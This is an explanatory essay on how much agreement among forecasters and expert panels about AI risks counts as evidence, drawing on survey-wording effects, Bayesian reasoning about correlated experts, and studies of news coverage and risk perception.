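# Does agreement among forecasters show that an AI threat is real?

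## What it means for forecasters to agree on a threat

Expert elicitation uses a set procedure to ask people for judgments, usually where statistics are scarce or absent. Researchers may ask an open question, provide a list to rank or request probabilities. They have long used this method to study hazards such as nuclear accidents. They now also use it for artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the events people fear from AI have not happened yet, so there is no record of them to count. Anyone who gives such a judgment is a forecaster, whether they build AI systems, write policy about them or make forecasts on many subjects. Convergence means that many forecasters name the same threat or give it similar probabilities.

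Agreement among forecasters looks like evidence that a threat is real. One engineer's worry may be a quirk, but it seems rash to ignore a worry that most of a roomful of engineers share. How much the agreement should count depends on what the organisers asked and how the forecasters came to hold the same view.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) asks almost every AI architect and leader in private which AI risk worries them most. Almost all name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly for anyone to stop. It adds that this is plausible but "isn't a likely scenario".

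Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) gave different answers in May and June 2026, when asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Deliberate weaponization of AI by people was in a lower tier, along with transport accidents.

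The two groups do not necessarily disagree, because one answered a question about worry and the other a question about likely causes. Someone could believe that an engineered pandemic is the worst thing AI might help cause, and still believe that a botched update at a power company is more likely to kill fifty people.

### Ways of asking

In open naming, the organisers offer no options and forecasters answer in their own words. Their answers therefore depend a good deal on salience, which is how readily something comes to mind because it is vivid, recent or much discussed. Salience and importance overlap. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) found experimentally that open answers, on balance, reflect the concerns people consider important.

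Answers to open-ended questions still vary a lot with small changes in wording. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, asked randomly chosen groups of Americans four versions of a "most important problem" question. When the question was about the country today, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When it was about the most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it", the figures were 10% and 25%. Wording can affect answers about AI in the same way. A forecaster who expects governments to contain a threat may leave it out when asked the first question, but put it at the top when asked to assume that nothing is done to stop it.

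Open-ended answers also have to be sorted, and how they are sorted affects how much agreement appears. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted several thousand free-text worries into 51 categories, and the largest, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Yet nearly a quarter of the answers fell under at least one of four related categories: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. If the team had merged those four, the combined category would have been the clear leader.

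Survey respondents who choose from a list have to recognize an answer, while those asked an open question have to recall one. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll that asked voters after the 2008 US election which issue had mattered most to them. Of those given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, while 35% of those given no list volunteered it. Only 8% of those given the list gave an answer outside the five, compared with 43% of those without it. So some of the agreement in a list survey comes from the choice of what to put on the list.

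In the study by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of the AI researchers ticked misinformation on a list, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), but only 8.8% wrote it down as their single greatest worry. Part of this gap arises because they could tick several items but name only one greatest worry. The 77% is not the share of researchers who worry most about misinformation.

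Rating threats is a different task again, because they no longer compete for one slot. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed that answers to the polling question about the "most important problem" mix how much people care about an issue with how badly things stand on it. The question also records only the top issue, so an issue can rise in the polls merely because another has become less prominent.

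Suppose forecaster $i$ gives threat $j$ a probability $p_{ij}$ and expects harm $h_{ij}$ if it happens. A common rule in risk management is to rank threats by the product, $w_{ij} = p_{ij} \times h_{ij}$. A forecaster who follows the rule and names one threat reports the $j$ with the largest $w_{ij}$ and leaves out all the other values. If a hundred forecasters all score threat A at 3.5 out of 5 and threat B at 3.4, all hundred name A, and readers of a headline about unanimous fear of A would not learn that the forecasters think B is almost as bad. If the scores vary by a few tenths among forecasters, some name A and others name B, although they still agree closely about both.

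A panel's ranking of AI risks can depend on the question it is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The five highest risks had final mean severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale, practically a tie. When the same panel chose their three top concerns from all 24 risks, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain such gaps, since the experts could choose concerns from outside their own fields but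 rated severity only within them. They also allow that experts may care about things the severity scale did not capture.

A probability is the most exact of these answers, and the only one we can later score against events. But it applies to a defined event, and it depends heavily on the definition. Saeri and colleagues used several thresholds for a catastrophe, including more than a million deaths. An earlier tournament had set the bar at 800 million, and its probabilities were accordingly far lower. Two forecasters can also give the same 10% while picturing different routes to the disaster, in which case they don't agree on the threat.

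### Four sources of agreement

In an invented example, water companies let an AI system schedule their pumps and valves, and some people fear that a faulty schedule will cut off a whole region's drinking water for weeks. An organiser asks a hundred forecasters to name the most serious AI threat, and sixty name the water failure. That result could have come about in at least four ways.

Sixty forecasters may agree because each has separate evidence. One has read the fault logs of a water company in Spain, another has tested the scheduling software and made it fail, and a third has handled insurance claims from a plant in Ohio. The rest have comparable evidence, and none relies on anyone else's.

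Sixty forecasters may agree because they have all read the same inspector's audit of one company. Their agreement then rests on shared information, meaning evidence that most of a panel already has. An average of their judgments counts that evidence many times, and the sixtieth forecaster's judgment adds almost nothing to the first. A careful audit can be worth more than sixty casual impressions, but if the inspector blundered, all sixty forecasters are wrong.

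Forecasters can agree on a threat because they have the same examples in mind. Last month a town lost its water for two days, and every channel showed people queuing at tankers. Few of the sixty forecasters know how often such systems fail, but the film came to mind when the organiser asked for a threat. Psychologists use the term "availability heuristic" for judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind.

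Three well-known forecasters raised the water failure at a conference, and fifty-seven others copied them. This is herding, or moving one's forecast toward those of others instead of reporting one's own evidence. In a model by Catonini (2023), experts who care about their reputation have a reason to lean toward what everyone already believes.

The division is adapted from the causal diagrams in *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013), which show how opinions come to match. The truth about a question can shape each person's opinion, directly or through evidence they all see. People can also influence one another. And something unrelated to the truth can push everyone the same way, as when sunny weather inclines jurors who have never spoken to each other toward mercy.

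It is harder to say whether a shared example counts as evidence than whether sunshine does. A town really did lose its water, which proves that the failure can happen, but much depends on how a forecaster uses the incident. A forecaster who goes on to ask how many towns ran the same software without trouble is treating it as evidence, while one who watches the film and looks no further is closer to the juror on a sunny day. Both kinds of forecaster are among the sixty, and their answers don't distinguish them.

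Philosophers also disagree about whether a copied opinion adds evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a listener should give no extra credit for extra voices when followers adopt all of a guru's beliefs, or when four people pass on a rumour without checking it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, answers that the principle behind these examples does not hold in general, and that an opinion which depends on another can still carry some weight. For instance, a follower who would have rejected an absurd claim has applied a filter, however coarse. The same difficulty arises in the later rounds of a Delphi study, where participants see both a chart of the group's answers and the written reasons. A revised rating looks the same whether the expert learned from a good reason or herded towards the chart.

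In each history, the organiser finds that sixty people out of a hundred name the threat. The histories differ in what the survey would have found if the water systems had been sound. With separate evidence, the Spanish logs and the software tests would have turned up little, and perhaps a handful of people would have named the threat. With one audit, the result would have depended on the inspector. A sound audit would have produced few names, and a mistaken one might still have produced all sixty. With the film, the number could have stayed close to sixty, because a single dramatic accident makes the news even when the systems are otherwise reliable. With copying, the result would have depended on three people. The probability theory of agreement also starts by comparing what a panel says when a danger is real with what it would say if the danger were not.

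Agreement on real panels comes from a mix of the four, and AI leaders' private worry about a pathogen could easily come partly from each. Companies run their own tests of what their models can do in biology. Their staff read much the same research. Everyone remembers COVID-19, which Axios compares the scenario to. A month before the column appeared, senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter warning of bioweapons made with AI. The worry may still be right, but "almost all of them" is a poor guide to how many separate reasons there are for it.

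### What signal would mean

A panel's choice of threats carries signal if the threats that forecasters name more often turn out to be more probable or more harmful than those they name less often. Readers need to see the bottom of the list as well as the top to check this, so a report that prints only the five most common answers doesn't give them enough information.

The test is also separate from the question of whether a threat is real. Suppose all twenty AI threats on a list are real. A panel that picked its top five by drawing lots would name five real threats, but its choice would carry no signal. If one of the five later came true, readers might credit the panel with foresight, although any other five from the list would also have been real threats.

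So a threat that most of a panel names can be real but overrated. Suppose the regional water failure has a 1% chance of happening in the next five years, and the sixty forecasters, with the film fresh in mind, put it at 20%. They are right that the danger exists but overestimate its probability by a factor of twenty. Showing that news coverage drove their answers would make their agreement weaker evidence, but the chance of a failure would still be 1%.

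A threat can also be serious when almost nobody names it. Suppose the same AI systems also write the water companies' maintenance records, and the records slowly drift away from the true state of the pipes. Over ten years this might do more damage than the dramatic failure, but without any single event that people could film. If the threat has no common name, five forecasters who mean the same thing may describe it in five ways, and a coder may file their answers under five headings. It may also be missing from a list because the list's author never thought of it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their scale, whose thresholds people may picture more easily for security disasters than for gradual social and economic change.

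Checking for signal means waiting to see what happens, but a warning can change the outcome. If sixty forecasters name the water failure and the companies respond by fitting manual valves, the failure may never happen. Someone who later counts disasters could not tell this threat from a false alarm, because neither would have caused harm.

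## How much agreement is worth in probability terms

In a hypothetical panel, ten forecasters all name the same AI threat. Before hearing from them, a reader thought there was a 10% chance that the threat was major. The reader also thinks each forecaster had a 40% chance of naming the threat if it is major and a 20% chance if it is minor. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false, so here it is two for each forecaster.

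Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{naming} \mid \text{major})}{P(\text{naming} \mid \text{minor})}$$

If one forecaster names the threat, the odds that it is real double from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. If all ten forecasters name it and are independent, the odds increase by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ to 1,024:9, a probability of about 99%.

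If all ten forecasters repeated the same report, which has a likelihood ratio of 2, their agreement counts as only one observation, because each would have repeated the report whether it was right or wrong. The probability is then 18%.

Independence here means independence once the truth is fixed. Good forecasters often agree because they follow the same facts, and that does no harm. The trouble starts when one forecaster's naming makes another's more likely even among minor threats. In *Experts*, Goldman works out what a second person, Y, adds after X has spoken:

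$$\frac{P(Y \text{ names it} \mid X \text{ names it, major})}{P(Y \text{ names it} \mid X \text{ names it, minor})}$$

If forecaster Y follows forecaster X 80% of the time whether or not the threat is real, the likelihood ratio of Y's agreement is 1, so it adds no evidence beyond X's forecast. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the threat is real. Y adds evidence by running a separate experiment, or by looking for flaws in X's reasons and being ready to reject them.

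### Forecasters who name something else

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a 1785 result by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. If jurors answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the jury grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

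Votes against matter as much as votes for. List, in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, examines a formula of Condorcet's in which confidence in a verdict depends only on each juror's competence and the margin between the two sides. If jurors are right 60% of the time, votes of 10 to 0 and 55 to 45 both multiply the odds that the verdict is right by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. This seems odd, and it depends on knowing the jurors' competence. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, drop that assumption and find that jury size matters too, because a unanimous vote suggests able jurors, while a 55 to 45 split suggests jurors who are close to guessing.

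In a threat survey, a forecaster's failure to name a threat is weak evidence against it, since choosing one threat does not mean dismissing another. If forecasters name a threat 40% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it is not, leaving it out has a likelihood ratio of 60/80, or 0.75.

Such weak votes add up on a large panel. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 26.8% of experts chose the leading concern, while random picks of three risks from 24 would give 12.5%. If all 272 experts answered, about 73 chose it and 199 did not. If their answers are independent, and each expert has a 40% chance of naming a major risk and a 20% chance of naming a minor one, these answers divide the odds that the risk is major by about 770, so it looks almost certainly minor. If the chances are 30% and 15%, each vote for the risk still doubles the odds, but the same set of answers multiplies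 them by more than 150,000. Nobody knows the true rates well enough to choose between these results. Both are so extreme because the calculation treats 272 experts as 272 separate pieces of evidence.

### Counting forecasters who overlap

Most panels lie somewhere between ten separate sources and one source repeated ten times. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". When every pair of forecasters is equally correlated, the effective number of forecasters is

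$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people on the panel and $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. When $r = 0$, one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and when $r = 1$, everyone makes the same error. The result, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as precise as the panel's.

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. Let each forecaster's error have variance $\sigma^2$, which is the average squared error when the errors centre on zero. The average of $n$ correlated forecasts then has variance $\sigma^2[1 + (n-1)r]/n$, while the average of $m$ independent ones has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives $n_{\text{eff}}$, which approaches $1/r$ from below as $n$ grows.

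With $r = 0.3$, a panel of 272 is worth $272/82.3$, or about 3.3 independent forecasters. A few other cases show how early the gains stop:

| Panel size | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At $r = 0.3$, the first ten forecasters provide most of the value, and the other 262 together add about as much as 0.6 of an independent forecaster. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) likewise write in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

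The value 0.3 is an illustration, because nobody has measured $r$ for a panel on AI threats. Measured correlations in other fields are often higher. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu report an average of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. The range was 0.76 to 0.79 for medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models. But these are correlations between judgments, and accurate judgments are similar because they follow the same truth. The formula needs the correlation between errors, which could be much lower.

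Broomell and Budescu also show that experts who weigh the evidence differently can still be closely correlated if the pieces of evidence are themselves correlated. Two AI forecasters may read different papers, but if both papers describe tests of the same model, this does little to make their forecasts independent. Broomell and Budescu discuss a result by Hogarth (1978) that a panel can gain more from adding a member who lowers its average correlation than from adding the most accurate expert still available. A panel of AI engineers might therefore learn more from an insurance analyst than from another excellent engineer.

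The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally precise, that every pair is equally correlated and that nobody leans consistently high or low. Clemen and Winkler gave special attention to errors that follow a joint bell curve, because the mathematics is manageable and the fit is often reasonable. The ceiling of $1/r$ can fail when forecasters differ in precision. For example, if two forecasters' errors have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.9, the best combination gives the worse forecast a negative weight. Its variance is 0.54, close to the 0.5 from averaging two independent forecasters as precise as the better one. Finding this combination requires knowing the variances and the correlation almost exactly, and nobody knows them that well for AI threats.

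The effective number can also be used in Bayes' rule. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, considers forecasters who give probabilities for a yes-or-no event and are equally skilled and equally correlated with one another. In log odds, where pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying, the panel's expected evidence is one forecaster's evidence times the effective number, $n/(1+(n-1)r)$.

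Applying Kahn's model to the ten namings with $r = 0.3$ gives a likelihood ratio of $2^{2.7}$, about 6.5, and a probability of 42%. If all 272 members of a larger panel named the threat, the probability would be 52%, and no panel, however large, could raise it above 53%. These figures are approximate because the model covers stated probabilities, not names on a list.

Kahn gives an example in which the starting probability is 50% and two slightly overconfident forecasters say 70% and 80%. If their forecasts are almost perfectly correlated, the best combined figure is 76%. If they are independent, it is 88%, higher than either forecast, because each forecaster has evidence the other lacks. In Kahn's simulations, a rule that treated correlated forecasters as independent scored much worse as the correlation and the panel grew.

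### When agreement is too complete

A single correlation describes overlap that is always there, but a panel may also face a rare failure that affects everyone at once. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% if innocent. In 1% of line-ups, a bias, such as a suspect who stands out, leads each witness to pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Beyond a certain point, each additional agreeing witness lowers it, because a long run of agreement is more likely to come from a biased line-up. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

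The same arithmetic applies to the panel of ten, now with a 1% chance that some event, such as a film all the forecasters have just watched, makes each of them 90% likely to name the threat whether it is major or minor. If three forecasters out of three name the threat, the reader's probability that it is major rises from 10% to 34%. If ten out of ten name it, the probability is only 10.3%. Independent forecasters who each name a major threat 40% of the time would all name it in about one panel in 10,000, so a unanimous panel has almost certainly been influenced by the shared event.

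This example is harsh because it assumes that the film is equally likely to appear whether the threat is major or minor. Gunn and colleagues also consider failures that are correlated with the truth. In one example, archaeologists test a Roman pot for a trace element that marks British clay, but a few factories added the element to their pots. If 80% of those factories' pots came from Britain, a long run of positive tests raises the probability of British origin to 80% instead of leaving it at even odds. Similarly, if a panel's members have only watched the news, their agreement provides only as much evidence as the news does.

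### What news coverage is worth

Coverage has a likelihood ratio like any other observation. If 60% of major threats and 20% of minor ones attract heavy coverage, the ratio is 3, and heavy coverage raises the reader's probability that a threat is major from 10% to 25%. If 50% of minor threats attract it, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to 12%. A lack of heavy coverage is also evidence, and at the original rates of 60% and 20% it lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%.

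Nimark (2013), in *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles*, proves for economic news that if editors are more likely to report unusual events, the mere existence of a report raises the odds that something unusual has happened, whatever the report contains. But agencies usually publish official statistics on a fixed schedule whatever the figures, so only the figures carry information. The evidence that news drives economies in this way is weaker than the proof. When Nimark fitted several versions of the model to US data, the version that fit best had a public signal that was always available.

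For an AI threat, the ratio depends on the kind of coverage. Coverage has a high ratio when a reporter spends months checking a danger and would drop the story if the danger turned out not to be real. A week of commentary after a chief executive's warning may be about equally likely whether the threat is major or minor. Editors would have shown the film of the town without water whether the scheduling software fails in one town in a hundred or one in ten thousand, so the film is weak evidence of how common failures are.

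News coverage should count as evidence only once, however high the likelihood ratio. A reader who has gone from 10% to 25% after seeing the news should stay at 25% after hearing that ten forecasters, who saw the same news and know nothing more, also name the threat. Counting the coverage again, even by treating all ten forecasters as one extra observation, would take the reader to 50%. Kahn's model avoids this double counting by including the information that the reader and all the forecasters share in the starting probability.

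### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The effective number measures how much random error remains in an average. It leaves out bias, the amount by which forecasters lean in the same direction on average. If that amount is $b$, the expected squared error of the panel's average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)r]}{n}$$

Averaging more forecasters reduces the scatter in their estimates but not the bias they share. Suppose forecasters overrate a threat by 10 percentage points on average, and their estimates scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. One forecaster is typically off by about 22 points, the average of a hundred independent forecasters by about 10.2, and the average of a million by about 10.

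Readers cannot tell from agreement alone whether experts share a bias. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers can allow for an expert's funding once they know about it. A bias across a whole field, such as a habit of overstating evidence to attract money, is harder to spot because any other expert they consult is likely to share it.

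People usually defend averaging by saying that it beats picking one person. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) measure a crowd's wisdom as the expected difference between an individual's error and the crowd's, and work out when a simple average is wise even though judgments are biased and correlated. For example, suppose the true probability of the water failure is again 1%, and three forecasters say 15%, 20% and 25%. Their squared errors are 196, 361 and 576, with a mean of about 378. The average forecast, 20%, has a squared error of 361. So the average beats a forecaster picked at random, as it always does when the forecasters differ and each is equally likely to be picked, but it is still twenty times the true probability.

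The average can lose its advantage if the reader has some idea whom to ask. A reader who consults the 15% forecaster eight times out of ten, and each of the others once, has a mean squared error of about 250, well below the average's 361. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that even then, some rule for combining the forecasts, fixed in advance, has a lower expected error than consulting one person this way. Weighting each forecast by how often the reader would consult that person gives 16.5%, with a squared error of about 240. That is slightly better, but still far from 1%.

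A bias shared by all forecasters does less damage when the panel only has to rank threats. If everyone adds ten percentage points to the probability of every threat, the ranking stays the same. But a film of queues at water tankers raises forecasters' estimates for the failure it shows but not for maintenance records that slowly go wrong, so it can put the wrong threat first.

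## Experiments on memory, news coverage and judged risk

A film of people queuing at water tankers can distort a panel's ranking only if people who saw it judge danger partly by what they remember. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, argued that people often judge this way, and named the habit the availability heuristic. For instance, someone may estimate the local divorce rate by recalling divorces among their acquaintances.

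Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. People are also good at estimating how much they can recall. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of other categories they could name in two minutes. Across sixteen categories, the average estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the average numbers that people named.

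But recall also depends on things unrelated to frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words that start with K than words with K third. For each letter, most people chose first place, and the median estimate was that it was twice as common there. Offering money for accuracy made no difference. In another experiment, people heard lists of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly thought there were more people of the sex with the famous names.

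These people could agree on a wrong answer without copying each other or reading the same news, because their memories work in similar ways. Familiarity with the material does not always prevent such mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1966 study by Phillips in which six editors of a student publication judged whether pairs of letters from their own writing came from the beginnings or the ends of words. All six leaned too far towards beginnings.

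*The availability heuristic revisited* describes an experiment in which 28 students gave their lowest frequency estimates when they believed something irrelevant was helping them remember, and their highest when they believed something irrelevant was making it harder. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people can sometimes give an example less weight when they think they know why it comes to mind so easily.

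### Causes of death in the newspaper

Death statistics allow a similar check on judgments about real dangers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) arranged 41 causes of death into 106 pairs and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each pair killed more Americans. They regarded the League members as among the best-informed citizens of Eugene, Oregon. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents together, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose it. The students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

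In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. They overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Even allowing for that, their estimates were too high for floods, tornadoes and cancer, and too low for heart disease, diabetes and asthma.

To find out whether news coverage could explain this, the team counted the deaths reported in the local daily newspaper on 184 days of 1975. The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. It never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. The team also asked 61 other people how often they had heard of each cause of death in the media, and whether anyone they knew had died of it.

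The table shows how closely each measure followed actual deaths, estimated deaths and overestimation, which is how far an estimate lay above the general trend. The estimates come from the group whose starting point was the number of motor accident deaths.

| Measure | Correlation with actual deaths | Correlation with estimated deaths | Correlation with overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths reported in the local paper | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
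| Hearing of such deaths in the media | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Deaths among people one knows | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

Newspaper coverage poorly reflected what killed people, but it predicted overestimation better than any other single measure. These correlations don't show that the coverage caused the errors. Tornadoes attract reporters, but people also remember the ones they hear about from neighbours.

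Combs and Slovic (1979) found that newspapers carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and that the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long (quoted in Seenthis' *Charting Death*). By the death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, diseases killed about 92 times as many people as homicides.

Warning people did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that memorable and well-publicised causes of death tend to seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this sway them. On 31 pairs of causes, the warned students came closest to the truth on 10 pairs, an unwarned group on 12 and the original students on 9. The team then showed new participants the earlier answers to 19 badly misjudged pairs and asked them to improve on those answers. Participants who also heard an explanation of the likely errors improved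 53.8% of the answers, and those who did not improved 52.4%. Asking a panel of forecasters to ignore the news would probably have little effect.

### What replicated and what did not

Textbooks took this work to show that people overestimate the risks that make the news. Lichtenstein and colleagues had not tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes of death differently, so Pachur (2024) tested this in *The perception of dramatic risks*. Pachur searched 816 articles and found two later studies that measured both news coverage and people's judgments for the same causes. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) questioned 45 people in Germany, and Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) questioned 85 in Switzerland.

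Pachur ranked the causes in each country by actual deaths, coverage and judged deaths, then compared the rankings. The results are Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two statistical models. The media ranked dramatic causes too high in all three countries, and the combined data favoured this finding by more than 2,000 to 1. People ranked them too high only in the American data, which favoured that finding by about 8 to 1. The German and Swiss data each favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by between 4 and 5 to 1, and the combined data from all three countries favoured no difference by about 7 to 1.

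With actual deaths held constant, the combined data favoured, by about 120 to 1, a link between how common participants judged a cause of death to be and the number of cases among people they knew. They counted against a link with media coverage by about 6 to 1, although the American data alone did show one.

Studies have replicated the distortion in the news but not its supposed effect on estimates of deaths. Pachur suggests that people discount examples from the media when they have better ones, which fits the experiment with the 28 students. The warning in the 1978 study may have had no effect because the students in that study were already discounting the news as well as they could.

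This is reassuring about panels, but it may not apply to AI threats. Acquaintances were the better source in these studies, and almost nobody knows anyone who has died in an AI-designed epidemic. An engineer may know colleagues whose pump software failed, but most other panel members have only the film to draw on. The tests also concerned how people rank death counts, and Pachur leaves open whether coverage changes how worried people are or which problems they consider important. Asking a panel to name its greatest worry is closer to those questions than to ranking death counts.

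News coverage can also be useful evidence. In Pachur's analysis, a cause that stood one place higher in the true ranking stood on average 0.74 places higher in coverage in the American and German data, and 0.48 places higher in the Swiss data. *Comparing frequency of online news coverage worldwide mortality and perceived risk* also reports that coverage correlated with both worldwide deaths and perceived risk. A forecaster with no other information would therefore rank causes of death much better from the news than by guessing. But reporters could follow deaths that had already happened. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, they can report only warnings, demonstrations and smaller accidents, and the mortality studies don't test how well coverage of those tracks the danger.

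### Stories and missing branches

Nobody can recall examples of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1973 that people instead imagine scenarios that lead from the present to the event, and judge its probability by how easily a plausible one comes to mind. They also suspected that one compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others.

Carroll (1978), *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, reported two experiments. In the first, which involved 97 undergraduates, participants imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, imagining a result was enough to make people judge it more likely. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes a similar effect in two experiments with mock jurors, who took the claim that a DNA match was a coincidence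 more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

Details make a story easier to picture, but each one is another thing that has to come true. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic requires five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole story has a probability of $0.7^5$, or about 17%, even though a reader may find every step convincing.

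Professional forecasters also make the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In a study published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked some forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be broken off. The second group gave the higher probability, which cannot be right, because relations are broken off in every case where both events happen.

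People also tend to overlook what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail, for a car that would not start, with some of the main branches removed. People should have moved the probability of the missing causes to the branch for all other problems, but they moved far too little of it. Car experts made much the same error as students. A panel that works from a list of AI threats with an "other" box may therefore give "other" too little probability.

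Working through scenarios in detail can lead forecasters to overestimate their probabilities. Tetlock (2005), in *Expert Political Judgment*, had experts consider scenarios for the future of particular countries. As they considered more possibilities in detail, they raised the probabilities they gave them, until the total for mutually exclusive outcomes exceeded 100%. An organiser can catch this error by checking that the total is 100%, but not when asking about only one threat.

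Stories can also lead a panel to consider more kinds of harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Without stories, 79% of the answers fell into three types: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. The study measured the spread of answers by entropy, which was 2.329 without stories, 2.927 with stories, and 3.701 with stories and discussion. These values are equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types of harm.

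Cultural harms, political harms and violence aided by technology appeared only among participants who had both stories and discussion. So the group without stories agreed partly because its members thought of only a few harms unaided. This doesn't mean the extra harms are likely. A varied set of stories is useful for drawing up a list of harms, but an organiser who tells the whole panel one story about a pathogen before asking for probabilities may raise its estimate of that risk.

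People can also underrate a threat because they fail to imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study by Kates (1962) in which people managing land on flood plains seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. A panel whose members have seen only small AI accidents could similarly underrate the risk of large ones.

### Experiments on AI news

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to read like the *New York Times*, so that they would differ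 in content but not in style.

The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The capability question also asked how likely AI was to cause the harm, so it is hard to tell whether people thought the harm was more probable or AI was more capable.

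Reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significant after the correction. There was no such drop in the third experiment, and people in all its groups thought present harms more likely than catastrophes.

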